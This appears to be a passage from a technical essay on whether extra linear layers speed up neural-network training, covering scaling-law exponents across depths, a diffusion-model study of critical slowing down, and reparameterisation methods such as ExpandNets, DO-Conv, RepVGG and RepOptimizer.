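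A single run is weak evidence when the learning rate is close to the largest that converges. For a two-layer linear model with one input and one output, *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) derives the exact learning rate that separates convergence from failure for almost every initialisation. If the target is y and training starts near zero, this rate is 1/|y|. At the boundary of the region from which training converges, an arbitrarily small change in the initial weights can send gradient descent to the saddle point at zero, or to a minimum with any layer norm from the smallest possible upwards. Initial weights drawn from one tiny square also took very different numbers of steps to reach a loss of 10⁻⁸. The fastest learning rate in a tuned comparison is often near the convergence limit, so a reliable comparison would average over many initialisations.

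### Schedules

One objection to comparing models at fixed learning rates is that practitioners usually change the rate during training. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting with a large rate, so that oscillations carry the network to a flat region, and then lowering it so that the network settles. For their parallel chains, Kim and Lee suggest starting with a small rate, while one chain is still taking shape and the curvature is highest, and raising it afterwards. Either schedule might let a deep network use learning rates that would fail if held fixed throughout training.

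Schedules help the plain model too, especially on ℓ_4 problems. In the example with y_1 = 1,000, one step with η = 10⁻⁶ brings a to within 0.2 of its target. If η is then raised to 1, both errors fall below 0.1 in fewer than 40 steps. The plain model at its best fixed rate needs 25 million steps, the two-layer network needs 13 million, and the end-to-end rule with a perfectly fitted step needs about 10,000.

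Such a schedule has to raise the learning rate at the right moment, and in this example raising it one step too early would make the plain model diverge. A deeper model doesn't need this timing, because the factor ‖w‖^{2−2/N} increases the steps as w grows. In the problem with the badly scaled input, this automatic increase speeds up training by a factor of more than 200 over any fixed learning rate. On the two-example problem the factor is two, because w stops growing just as larger steps become safe.

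## With the square loss, does the data decide whether depth helps?

The speed-ups on ℓ_4 problems need a loss that flattens as the errors shrink. The square loss has the same curvature everywhere, so any gain from depth has to come from the data, specifically how much the inputs vary in each direction and how the solution is spread over those directions.

### What changes at p = 2

In the two-example problem, one gradient step on the plain model multiplies each weight's error e by 1 − ηe^{p−2}, so the large label slows both weights when p = 4. With p = 2 the factor is 1 − η for both weights, whatever their labels. At η = 1 both reach their targets in one step, so adding layers cannot speed up training.

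Gradient descent on the square loss is slow when the inputs differ in size. The first example of this kind has curvatures 100 and 1 and both targets at 1. At the largest stable step size, the factor ‖w‖^{2−2/N} cancels out, so only the N-fold larger step along w can change how fast the two directions converge relative to each other. Here it slows convergence slightly, because it raises the condition number at the minimum from 100 for the plain model to 113 for two layers and 134 for three.

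Setting the steep target to 0 reverses the result. The solution then lies along the shallow direction, which depth favours, and the condition number falls to 50 with two layers and 33 with three. So depth can gain a factor of up to N under the square loss, but only in one direction of weight space, and realistic data have many slow directions.

### Hard and easy tasks

Theorists describe such data with power laws. Rotate the inputs so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and rank the coordinates from the largest variance to the smallest. Let the variance of coordinate i be λ_i = i^{−a} and its true weight be β_i = i^{−b}. The square loss is then

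L(w) = ½ Σ_i λ_i (β_i − w_i)²

Under gradient flow on the plain model, starting from zero, the error in coordinate i shrinks as exp(−λ_i t). At time t the model has learned the coordinates with λ_i well above 1/t and has hardly started on those with λ_i well below it. The remaining loss is roughly the sum of λ_i β_i² over the coordinates it hasn't learned. Beyond rank k this sum is proportional to k^{−(a+2b−1)}, which equals λ_k^s with

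s = (a + 2b − 1)/a

Setting λ_k = 1/t shows that the plain model's loss falls as t^{−s}. Here s is the task exponent, not the mode strength s in earlier formulas. A small s means a hard task, in which much of the solution lies in directions where the inputs barely vary. For example, with a = 2, b = 0.1 gives s = 0.6 and b = 0.9 gives s = 1.4.

The boundary between hard and easy tasks is s = 1, where b = ½. For s > 1, the true weight vector has a finite length however many coordinates there are. For s < 1, the sum of the β_i² grows without limit, so w keeps getting longer as the model learns more coordinates, and a preconditioner that depends on the length of w can keep growing too.

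Hard tasks (s < 1) may be more common than easy ones (s > 1). Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) argue in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* that s < 1 describes real datasets better, although much of the theory assumes s > 1.

### One exponent for all depths, or one for each

Bordelon and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear model on such tasks. If the layers barely move from their random starting values, the network behaves like the plain model and the loss falls as t^{−s}. If the layers move substantially, the exponent rises to 2s/(1+s) on hard tasks, which is nearly double s for the hardest ones, and stays at s on easy tasks.

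Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, derived equations for the average training path of wide linear networks of any depth. They concluded that the exponent 2s/(1+s) holds for any number of hidden layers, so only the first extra layer would matter.

In October 2026, Watanabe and colleagues proved that on hard tasks the exponent rises with every added layer. Their proof uses a second measure of time so that networks of different depths can be compared.

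### A clock driven by the length of w

For balanced layers, the end-to-end flow is

dw/dt = ‖w‖^{2−2/N} (h + (N−1) proj_w h), with h_i = λ_i (β_i − w_i)

Define a clock τ that runs at the speed of the common factor:

dτ/dt = ‖w‖^{2−2/N}

In the plain model, τ is ordinary time. In a deeper network, τ advances slowly while w has a small norm and faster as the norm grows.

The projection term is awkward, but it disappears if we follow the first layer instead of w. With hidden layers of width 1, the first layer is z = w/‖w‖^{(N−1)/N}, the same vector that turned the end-to-end flow into a mirror flow. Measured by the clock, it follows

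dz_i/dτ = λ_i (β_i/‖w‖^{(N−1)/N} − z_i)

Each z_i moves towards its target at rate λ_i, and depth affects only how the target drifts as w grows. Watanabe and colleagues solve this equation for the two extremes. Where λ_i is well above 1/τ, z_i is close to its target and w_i is close to β_i. Where λ_i is well below 1/τ, w_i is between λ_i τ β_i and 2λ_i τ β_i, a small fraction of β_i. The border between learned and unlearned coordinates is therefore at λ_i ≈ 1/τ, as in the plain model with τ in place of t, so the loss falls as τ^{−s} at every depth.

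What differs is how fast the clock runs. By the time it reads τ, the network has learned about τ^{1/a} coordinates, and the squared length of w is roughly the sum of their β_i². On a hard task this sum grows as τ^{1−s}. At s = 1 it grows as log τ, and on an easy task it levels off. For s < 1 the clock speed is then

dτ/dt ∝ τ^{(1−s)(N−1)/N}

so that τ ∝ t^{N/[1+s(N−1)]}. Putting this into τ^{−s} gives the loss in training time:

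- t^{−sN/[1+s(N−1)]} for s < 1;
- t^{−1} (log t)^{−(N−1)/N} for s = 1;
- t^{−s} for s > 1.

The table compares the two predictions for s = 0.4. The last column follows from the exponents of Watanabe and colleagues.

| Depth | Exponent, Watanabe and colleagues | Exponent, Bordelon and Pehlevan | Factor by which time must grow to cut the loss tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 316 |
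| N = 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 56 |
| N = 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 32 |
| N = 4 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 24 |

As N grows, the exponent approaches 1 for every hard task, so each further layer adds less.

### Where the two derivations part

Both arguments depend on how fast the layers grow. In a balanced network every layer has squared length ‖w‖^{2/N}, and the flow above implies that it grows at the rate 2w·h at any depth. On a hard task, w·h and the loss both fall as τ^{−s}. If τ ∝ t^χ, the squared length of a layer therefore grows as t^{1−sχ}.

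The clock speed is this squared length raised to the power N − 1, because ‖w‖^{2−2/N} = (‖w‖^{2/N})^{N−1}. Since the clock speed is also proportional to t^{χ−1}, the exponents have to satisfy

χ − 1 = (N−1)(1 − sχ)

which gives χ = N/[1+s(N−1)], as before. Bordelon and Pehlevan used χ − 1 = 1 − sχ for every depth. That is the two-layer relation, and it gives χ = 2/(1+s).

Their relation holds approximately early in training if the layers start at a substantial size. While a layer's squared length has grown by only a small fraction x, its (N − 1)th power has grown by a fraction of about (N − 1)x, which is still linear in x. Bordelon and Pehlevan worked in a similar limit, where the layers move little, and report that their exponent fits simulations well. The linear approximation fails once the layers have outgrown their starting size. For a network with four hidden layers, one of the cases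 Bordelon and Pehlevan simulated, the two formulas give 0.57 and 0.77 at s = 0.4. Watanabe and colleagues say that the two settings are too different for a direct comparison, but the step that fails beyond two layers is clear, and they prove their own version without assuming that step.

The proof doesn't require exact balance. The layers start with random Gaussian entries and have widths proportional to the number of inputs d, and the proof bounds the effect of the imbalance. Its result about speed has two limits. When the starting weights are small, it counts time only after w has left the region around zero, which omits the long delay that deeper networks have there. It also applies only until the clock reaches the order of d^a. By then the network has begun to learn the weakest coordinate, and after that the loss falls exponentially in τ.

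### Tests on synthetic data, images and ReLU networks

Watanabe and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers on synthetic tasks with 2,048 inputs. At s = 0.6, the loss fell more steeply with each added layer. At s = 1.4, the loss followed the same power law over time at all four depths.

These runs started from small weights. The theorem for ordinary starting weights, with layers of size about 1, covers only hard tasks, where the predicted exponents are difficult to see. On a task with s = 0.4, the fitted exponents approached the predicted ones as the number of inputs rose from 128 to 8,192, but more slowly for deeper networks. The power law takes over only when the layers are much larger than they were at the start, and the layers of a deeper network grow less before it ends. According to the formulas, with 8,192 inputs, each layer can grow about 21-fold in a two-layer network but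 only about 4.6-fold in a four-layer one, up to constant factors. A deep network on a dataset of moderate size may therefore never show its full exponent.

The image test used CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million small colour pictures, to train linear models to separate aeroplanes from everything else. The data were close to a power law, with s of about 0.48. For that value, the formula predicts exponents of 0.48, 0.65, 0.73 and 0.79 with one to four layers. The loss did fall more steeply with depth, and the four curves nearly coincided when plotted against the clock. Each curve came from a single random start.

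They also trained networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero, on the synthetic tasks, using two, three and four layers. At s = 0.6, the deeper networks had lower loss late in training. At s = 1.4, the curves crossed and no depth had a consistent advantage. This pattern agrees with the theory, but the gaps between depths were smaller than in linear networks. The runs did not include a one-layer model, so they test only whether a third and fourth layer help.

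### A diffusion model that two layers learn faster

In a second 2026 study, *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (Del Bono, Biroli and colleagues), depth also helps under the square loss, but for a different reason. A diffusion model generates data by starting from noise and removing it little by little. It does this with a network trained to fit the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. The study uses data whose exact score is linear, so one linear layer can represent it and adding a second does not let the model express anything more. The data are configurations of a model of magnetism on a lattice with M sites along each side, in a limit where the fluctuations are Gaussian.

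Their network is a convolution, so it treats waves of different wavelength separately. Each wave has its own weight u. If a wave has variance c in the data, the correct weight is 1/c (at low noise) and the loss is

½c(u − 1/c)²

so the curvature is c. At the phase transition the variance is proportional to the square of the wavelength. On a two-dimensional lattice the largest variance is then about M²/2 times the smallest, a ratio of 128 for M = 16 and about 8,000 for M = 128.

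With one layer, the longest wave limits the learning rate to below 2/c_max, and the short waves then need a number of steps proportional to M². Physicists see the same scaling in ordinary simulations of such systems and call it critical slowing down.

With two layers that start equal, u is the square of a layer's weight, and gradient flow gives

du/dt = 2u(1 − cu)

While u is small, it grows at the same rate for every wave, whatever its variance. At the solution u = 1/c, the preconditioner is 2/c, so the curvature of the layered loss is (2/c)·c = 2 for every wave. Two layers therefore remove the ill-conditioning. Gradient descent is stable at a learning rate that doesn't depend on M, and training takes a number of steps proportional to log M because the weights have to grow from their small starting values.

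The result depends on the layers starting at a size of about 1/M. Standard initialisation starts them at about 1, and the long waves then require a learning rate smaller by a factor of M², which cancels the gain.

Going beyond two layers doesn't help here. At depth N the curvature at the solution is N c^{2/N−1}, which is the same for all waves only if N = 2. In deeper networks the curvature is lower for waves with a larger variance, so those waves become the slow ones. Del Bono and colleagues find that training time grows as M^{2−4/N} for N ≥ 3, which is M^{2/3} for three layers and M for four, and approaches M² again for very deep networks.

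Their simulations agree with the two main rates. On a lattice of side 16, the time to learn a wave was inversely proportional to its variance with one layer but depended only logarithmically on it with two. They then trained two-layer models for sides 16, 32, 64 and 128 with 175, 200, 225 and 250 passes over the data. This added 25 passes each time the side doubled, consistent with logarithmic growth. The power spectra of the generated samples were indistinguishable from the correct ones.

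Standard optimisers did worse on the one-layer model. Momentum with its best settings reduced the scaling from M² to M. AdaGrad and Adam did not converge to the exact solution when they worked on the convolution's weights directly. But a hand-written preconditioner would beat both. The one-layer loss separates into waves whose variances we can measure from the data, and dividing each wave's gradient by its variance solves the problem in a single step.

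The two-layer network applies this preconditioner automatically because the correct weight is largest exactly where the curvature is smallest. More generally, when the modes are separate, a mode with curvature c in the plain model and target σ has curvature Ncσ^{2−2/N} at the balanced solution of an N-layer network. The table gives the resulting condition number for two modes, one steep (c = 100) and one shallow (c = 1).

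| Targets (steep, shallow) | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 and 1 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 1 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 46,000 |

The first row has the same structure as the diffusion problem, and the last row has the opposite structure. Whitened inputs give all modes the same curvature, so unequal targets can only make the conditioning worse. Saxe and colleagues found that depth slows training in this setting.

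### Does the gain on hard tasks survive in steps?

The two-layer score saves steps because each wave has its own preconditioner. A network with a single output multiplies the gradient by ‖w‖^{2−2/N} in every direction, with an extra factor of N along w. This scaling can't equalise the curvatures of many directions, so the continuous-time exponents for hard tasks need not carry over to step counts. The argument below is deduced from the formulas of Watanabe and colleagues and does not appear in their paper.

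One step of gradient descent with learning rate η advances the clock by η‖w‖^{2−2/N}. The steepest direction of the data has curvature λ_1, and the preconditioner multiplies the step there by at least ‖w‖^{2−2/N}. A step is therefore stable only if

η ‖w‖^{2−2/N} λ_1 < 2

The left side is λ_1 times the clock's advance, so a stable step advances the clock by less than 2/λ_1 at any depth. After n steps, the clock reads at most 2n/λ_1. The loss falls as τ^{−s} at every depth, so it can fall no faster than n^{−s}. The plain model already achieves this exponent with a fixed learning rate just below its limit.

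A fixed learning rate makes things slightly worse for the deep network. On a hard task w keeps growing, so η has to be small enough for the longest w that training will reach, and the early steps advance the clock by less than they could. If every model runs at the same fraction of its own limit, a network of depth N needs about

N/[1+s(N−1)]

times as many steps as the plain model to bring the clock to the same final reading, not counting the escape from zero. For s = 0.4, that is 1.4 times as many for two layers and 1.7 times for three. It is also exactly the factor by which depth raises the exponent in continuous time. Plotted against steps on logarithmic axes, the deep network's loss does fall more steeply, but its clock starts far behind that of the plain model and only catches up towards the end.

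Watanabe and colleagues didn't test this, because they used the same small learning rate at every depth. The next table shows how far that rate was from each model's limit, for their task with s = 0.6 and 2,048 inputs. In that task, the true weight vector has a length of about 24. The limits apply to balanced layers at the solution.

| Depth | Exponent in time | Largest stable learning rate | Learning rate used |
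| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 1 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.01 |
| N = 2 | 0.75 | 0.085 | 0.01 |
| N = 3 | 0.82 | 0.030 | 0.01 |
| N = 4 | 0.86 | 0.017 | 0.01 |

The four-layer network's learning rate was more than half of its stability limit, while the plain model's was a two-hundredth of its own. To reach a clock reading of 5,000, the end of the range used for fitting exponents, the plain model needs 500,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 but only 5,000 at a rate of 1. A network of any depth needs at least 2,500 stable steps to get there. In the CIFAR-5M runs, the shared learning rate was 0.002, a thousandth of the plain model's limit.

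The limits in the table fall with depth mainly because of the factor ‖w‖^{2−2/N} in Marion and Chizat's formula. On hard tasks this factor grows without bound as the number of inputs rises.

A learning-rate schedule doesn't preserve depth's advantage in the exponent either. If η shrinks as w grows so that every step stays close to the stability limit, the deep network has an effective step size of almost 2/λ_1 and only matches the plain model's speed. In continuous time, the plain model can get the same exponent as the deep network without extra layers if its learning rate grows in proportion to ‖w‖^{2−2/N}. In discrete steps, this rate soon reaches 2/λ_1 and can't grow further.

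The argument does not rule out constant-factor differences between depths, since the loss at a given clock reading can vary with depth, and a deep network may gain something from its larger steps along w. It also assumes step sizes below the stability limit, above which the linear networks of Ghosh and colleagues failed to converge. Watanabe and colleagues proved their theorem for gradient flow on the exact expected loss and list training in discrete steps on random batches as an open problem.

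## Do extra linear layers speed up nonlinear networks?

We can replace any weight matrix in a nonlinear network with a product of two or more matrices. As long as there is no activation function between them, the network still computes the same set of functions. Adding ordinary layers is different because each new layer brings its own nonlinearity, as in the ReLU runs of Watanabe and colleagues.

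Part of the linear theory also applies to nonlinear networks. If the steps are tiny and the inserted layers start balanced, each product W that replaces a single matrix follows the end-to-end rule. The derivation uses only the current gradient of the loss with respect to W, so it still holds when that gradient depends on all the other layers. Whether the whole network trains faster also depends on how the other layers respond.

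The inserted layers also have to be wide enough that the network can still represent the same functions. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) reports that a linear layer of k units between the inputs and the hidden layer of a shallow network "sped up learning dramatically". But k was much smaller than the number of inputs D and the number of hidden units H, so two matrices with k(H + D) weights in total replaced one with HD. The new network could represent fewer functions and each step took less computation, so the speedup can't be attributed to depth. Low-rank fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network by learning a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, is an unsuitable test of acceleration for the same reason.

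### The MNIST test

Arora and colleagues ended their 2018 experiments with a small image classifier, the convolutional network from TensorFlow's tutorial on the MNIST handwritten digits. It has convolution and pooling layers followed by two dense (fully connected) layers, and the tutorial trains it by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. They replaced the hidden dense layer's 3136×512 matrix with two matrices, 3136×512 and 512×512, and the output layer's 512×10 matrix with two more, 512×10 and 10×10. This added about 250,000 weights to the original 1.6 million.

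With the tutorial's own settings, the loss on the training batches fell much faster in the enlarged network. Arora and colleagues then tried base learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.5 for each network and kept the fastest, and the gap was similar. Varying the standard deviation of the inserted layers' starting weights from 0.001 upwards made almost no difference. They describe the enlarged network as "orders of magnitude faster" than the original in all of these runs.

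The experiment used one small network, and they measured training loss per iteration, not accuracy on new digits. They call it a "sanity test" and expect the effect of depth on nonlinear networks to be mixed. Nadav Cohen said at the time that other convolutional networks also trained faster with extra linear layers, but the speedup was much smaller.

The inserted layers started far from balanced. Let A be the first matrix of the hidden pair and B the second, so that W = BA. Balance requires B^T B = AA^T. All the layers' weights started with a standard deviation of 0.1, so each diagonal entry of B^T B, a sum of 512 squared weights, was about 5, while each diagonal entry of AA^T, a sum of 3,136 squared weights, was about 31. For the output pair, the corresponding values were about 0.1 and 5.

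We can still work out how far the first step moves each product. For a small learning rate, and leaving momentum aside, W changes by

−η(BB^T G + G A^T A)

Averaged over the random starting weights, BB^T and A^T A are each about 5 times the identity in the hidden pair, so the first step moves the product about ten times as far as the same gradient would move a single matrix. In the output pair, it moves the product about 0.2 times as far. Adding the extra layers therefore changes the ratio between the hidden and output layers' effective learning rates by a factor of about 50, and a search over one learning rate for the whole network can't give the original network that ratio.

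The runs with other starting scales suggest that this isn't the main explanation. The factors are proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so at 0.001 they are 10,000 times smaller, yet training was about as fast. With two layers, the time to escape from near zero grows only logarithmically as the starting scale shrinks, which may be why the scale mattered so little.

The small-step assumption is also doubtful here, because ordinary nonlinear networks tend to train at the edge of stability. The tutorial also uses momentum, which changes the quantities that training conserves.

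### Expanding small networks and folding them back

After training, multiplying the inserted matrices together gives a single matrix with the same outputs, so the extra layers add no computation when the network is in use. In ExpandNets, Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann use this idea to train a compact network in an expanded form and then contract it to its original size.

Most of the expanded layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. One method replaces a k×k convolution with a 1×1, a k×k and another 1×1 convolution, with four times as many channels in between. A 3×3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels grows from 36,864 weights to 622,592. The other replaces a large kernel with a chain of 3×3 kernels, so a 7×7 kernel becomes three layers.

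They tested both methods on a small network with 7×7 kernels, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour images with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Part expanded | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.63 | 46.63 |
| Dense layer only, much as in 2018 | 78.64 | 46.59 |
| Convolutions, into 1×1, 7×7 and 1×1 | 78.47 | 46.90 |
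| Convolutions, into three 3×3 | 80.27 | 48.55 |

The standard deviations across runs are between 0.2 and 0.7, so only the last row shows a clear gain. Expanding the dense layer, which had worked well for the MNIST training loss, did not improve accuracy here.

The 1×1 method did help on MobileNet, a larger compact network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.61% to 91.79%, but each pass over the data took 22.8 seconds instead of 13.1. Guo and colleagues also trained the plain network for as long as the expanded one had taken, and it reached 88.87%, slightly less than with the normal schedule. If expansion had only made training faster, the plain network should have caught up with the extra time, so expansion seems to have produced a better final network.

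It is less clear that the plain networks were trained with good settings. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, expansion raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2 from 63.75% to 65.62%. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *ExpandNets* (2020), one referee pointed out that the original MobileNetV2 paper gives 72.00% for the same network, so expansion recovered less than a quarter of the shortfall. Guo and colleagues trained for only 90 passes over the data, which may partly explain the shortfall.

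Another NeurIPS referee pointed out more generally that the contracted network has the same form as the plain one, so the plain network can hold the better weights. The referee suspected that nobody had found the best settings for training the plain network directly.

*Boosting Pruned Networks with Linear Over-parameterization* (2022) uses the same idea to repair networks after pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. The method expands the pruned layers, trains them further and collapses them back to their pruned size. It also guides this training with similarities between the layers' activations, so its results would not isolate the effect of depth.

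### DO-Conv

In *DO-Conv*, Cao, Lischinski and colleagues (2020) added linear layers to standard networks such as ResNets, which are larger and more accurate than the networks above. A 3×3 convolution with C output channels has a C×9 weight matrix for each input channel. DO-Conv writes this matrix as W D^T, where W is C×9 and D is 9×9, so each input channel gets its own two-layer linear network.

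Folding happens during training as well as after it. Each training step multiplies W by D^T once and then applies an ordinary convolution with the result. On a 56×56 feature map, folding adds about 0.3% to the multiplications in the forward pass.

D starts as the identity, so the network initially computes exactly what the plain one would. The update of the product is then close to plain gradient descent. A small step changes W D^T by

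−η(G DD^T + WW^T G)

With D equal to the identity, the first term is the plain gradient step. Balance would also require W^T W to be the identity, but under the common He initialisation, with equal numbers of input and output channels, it is only about 2/9 of the identity. The second term therefore adds about 22% to the gradient in nine of the C output directions and nothing in the others. When Cao and colleagues initialised D randomly instead, the accuracy gain on a 50-layer ResNet fell from 0.44 to 0.18 percentage points.

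Batch normalisation also removes the growing steps and the momentum-like term of the 2018 warm-up model. In a ResNet it follows each convolution and rescales every output channel to a standard size, so multiplying the kernel by a positive number leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient g is therefore at right angles to the kernel. In the warm-up model, w = w_1 w_2 with a scalar w_2, and the gradient for w_2 is w_1^T g, which is now zero. Without weight decay, w_2 never changes at any step size, and the extra layer only multiplies the learning rate by the constant w_2². DO-Conv can still affect training because its 9×9 matrix can do more than rescale the kernel. Cao and colleagues suggest that normalisation and extra linear layers may work for the same reasons.

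They replaced the convolutions and changed no other setting, so both versions used hyperparameters that others had tuned for the plain networks. The table below gives the ImageNet results for one family of ResNets. The third column is the accuracy published for the same plain network in GluonCV, the software library they used.

| Layers in the ResNet | Plain, their run (%) | Plain, GluonCV (%) | Change with DO-Conv (points) |
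| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 71.08 | 70.94 | +0.71 |
| 34 | 74.35 | 74.65 | +0.77 |
| 50 | 77.56 | 77.67 | +0.44 |
| 101 | 79.14 | 79.20 | +0.25 |
| 152 | 79.60 | 79.69 | +0.10 |

Two trainings of the same plain network differ by up to 0.3 points in this table, so the gains for 101 and 152 layers could be noise. On CIFAR-10, DO-Conv slightly lowered the accuracy of three of the four ResNets with 110 or more layers. On an object-detection task, using it only in the detection stage made no difference to the main score, and using it throughout added 0.3 points.

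Cao and colleagues also plot training curves for these ResNets and report that DO-Conv converges faster and to lower errors. This is weaker evidence of speed than the 2018 MNIST runs, where each network had its own learning rate. Here both networks share a schedule in which the learning rate falls to zero after 120 passes. The plain network might have matched DO-Conv's early progress with a different rate.

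### Branches side by side

*RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds parallel branches instead of layers in sequence. During training, the network adds the output of each 3×3 convolution to that of a parallel 1×1 convolution and, where their shapes match, a direct connection from input to output. Each branch has its own batch normalisation.

After training, the block can be folded into a single convolution. Each normalisation becomes a fixed scaling that can be merged into the kernel before it. The direct connection is equivalent to a 1×1 convolution whose kernel is the identity matrix, so all the 1×1 kernels can be added to the centre of the 3×3 kernel. The folded network is a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions with ReLU activations. It exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet, a first for a plain network according to Ding, Zhang and colleagues, who also report that it runs 83% faster than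 a 50-layer ResNet. Training, however, is slower because of the extra branches.

Folding doesn't change a network's outputs in ordinary arithmetic, but the folded network can lose accuracy when its weights are rounded. Rounding the weights of one folded RepVGG network to 8 bits to save memory cut its accuracy from about 78% to 54.55%.

### Moving the branches into the optimiser

In *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022) get the benefit of such branches without building them. They start with a simplified block in which two kernels A and B have constant scales α and β, so the block applies the kernel

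W = αA + βB

If G is the gradient with respect to W, the gradients for A and B are αG and βG. One step of gradient descent on both kernels changes W by

−η(α² + β²)G

A single kernel W therefore follows exactly the same path if we start it from the same combined value and multiply its gradient by α² + β². Unlike the end-to-end rule, this holds for steps of any size and with momentum, because W is a sum of the trained kernels, not a product. This sum is the fixed change of variables w = Sz from the introduction.

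For a 3×3 convolution in parallel with a 1×1 convolution and an identity connection, the multiplier depends on the weight's position in the kernel. If all the scales are 1, the multiplier is 3 for the central weights that link a channel to itself, 2 for the other central weights and 1 for the rest. These multipliers act as an explicit diagonal preconditioner.

Ding and colleagues choose the scales by training an auxiliary network in which each channel's scale is a trainable parameter. This gives each channel's kernel one extra trainable number, as in the 2018 warm-up model. They train this network on CIFAR-100, which takes about 0.2% of the computation of the ImageNet training, and then fix the final scales as constants. In effect, they use an extra layer to find a preconditioner and then discard the layer.

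The next table shows the ImageNet accuracy of one plain network after 120 passes over the data. RepOptimizer is gradient descent with these multipliers.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| RepVGG branches, folded after training | 78.41 |
| RepOptimizer | 78.47 |
| RepOptimizer with all scales set to 1 | 77.59 |
| RepOptimizer without the matching start | 77.42 |
| The matching start without the multipliers | 77.07 |
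| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.91 |
| Adam | 76.14 |
| AdamW | 75.03 |

The RepOptimizer performed as well as the branched network and processed 380 images per second on each graphics card, against 213. Both methods took the same number of passes through the data, so the 1.8-fold speed-up came from faster steps. The multipliers replaced the branches, which supports the view that a network can get the effect of extra linear structure without containing it.

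The evidence doesn't extend to stacked layers, whose preconditioner changes with the weights. The equivalence isn't exact for RepVGG either, because its batch normalisation is nonlinear during training.

Setting every scale to 1, which needs no search, produced about 0.7 of the 1.6 points gained over stochastic gradient descent. So a crude change to the plain network's starting weights and to the learning rates of some of its weights improves it noticeably. This fits the ExpandNets referee's suspicion that standard settings make plain networks look worse than they are. Adam did worse than plain stochastic gradient descent here but beat even the deeper linear network on the gas-sensor task. However, that task measured how fast the training loss fell, while this one measures accuracy on new images.

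### Extra layers under Adam and Muon

Practitioners usually train transformers, the networks behind current language models, with AdamW or a similar optimiser. Some use Muon, which turns each layer's update into a matrix whose singular values are all roughly equal. The end-to-end rule doesn't describe either optimiser, because its updates are proportional to the gradient, while AdamW and Muon largely discard the gradient's size.

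A chain of scalar layers gives an idea of what changes under Adam or Muon. Consider an idealised Adam that moves every weight by η per step in whichever direction lowers the loss. For a single number, an idealised Muon does the same. Two positive layers a and b then move by equal amounts in the same direction, so training conserves a − b, whereas gradient flow conserves a² − b². If the layers start at 1 and 0.1 and their product grows to 1, a² − b² roughly doubles, from 0.99 to 1.97. Layers that start equal stay equal, as they do under gradient flow.

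The slow start near zero also disappears. With η = 0.001, four equal layers that start at 0.01 take about 990 steps to reach a product of 1, and a single weight takes about 1,000. Under gradient flow, the four layers need a time of about 5,000 to leave the region near zero, while the single weight needs a time of about 1.

In general, a chain of N equal layers needs N times as many steps as a single weight with the same final precision, although the chain can reach large targets sooner when both use the same learning rate. If the target is 16, each of four layers only has to reach 2, which takes 1,990 steps, while the single weight needs about 16,000. But near the target, moving all four layers by 0.001 changes their product by about 0.032, so the product keeps jumping around the target by up to about that much. A single weight with η = 0.032 has the same final precision and arrives in 500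 steps, about a quarter as many as the chain. A learning rate that shrinks during training would relax this limit on precision for both models.
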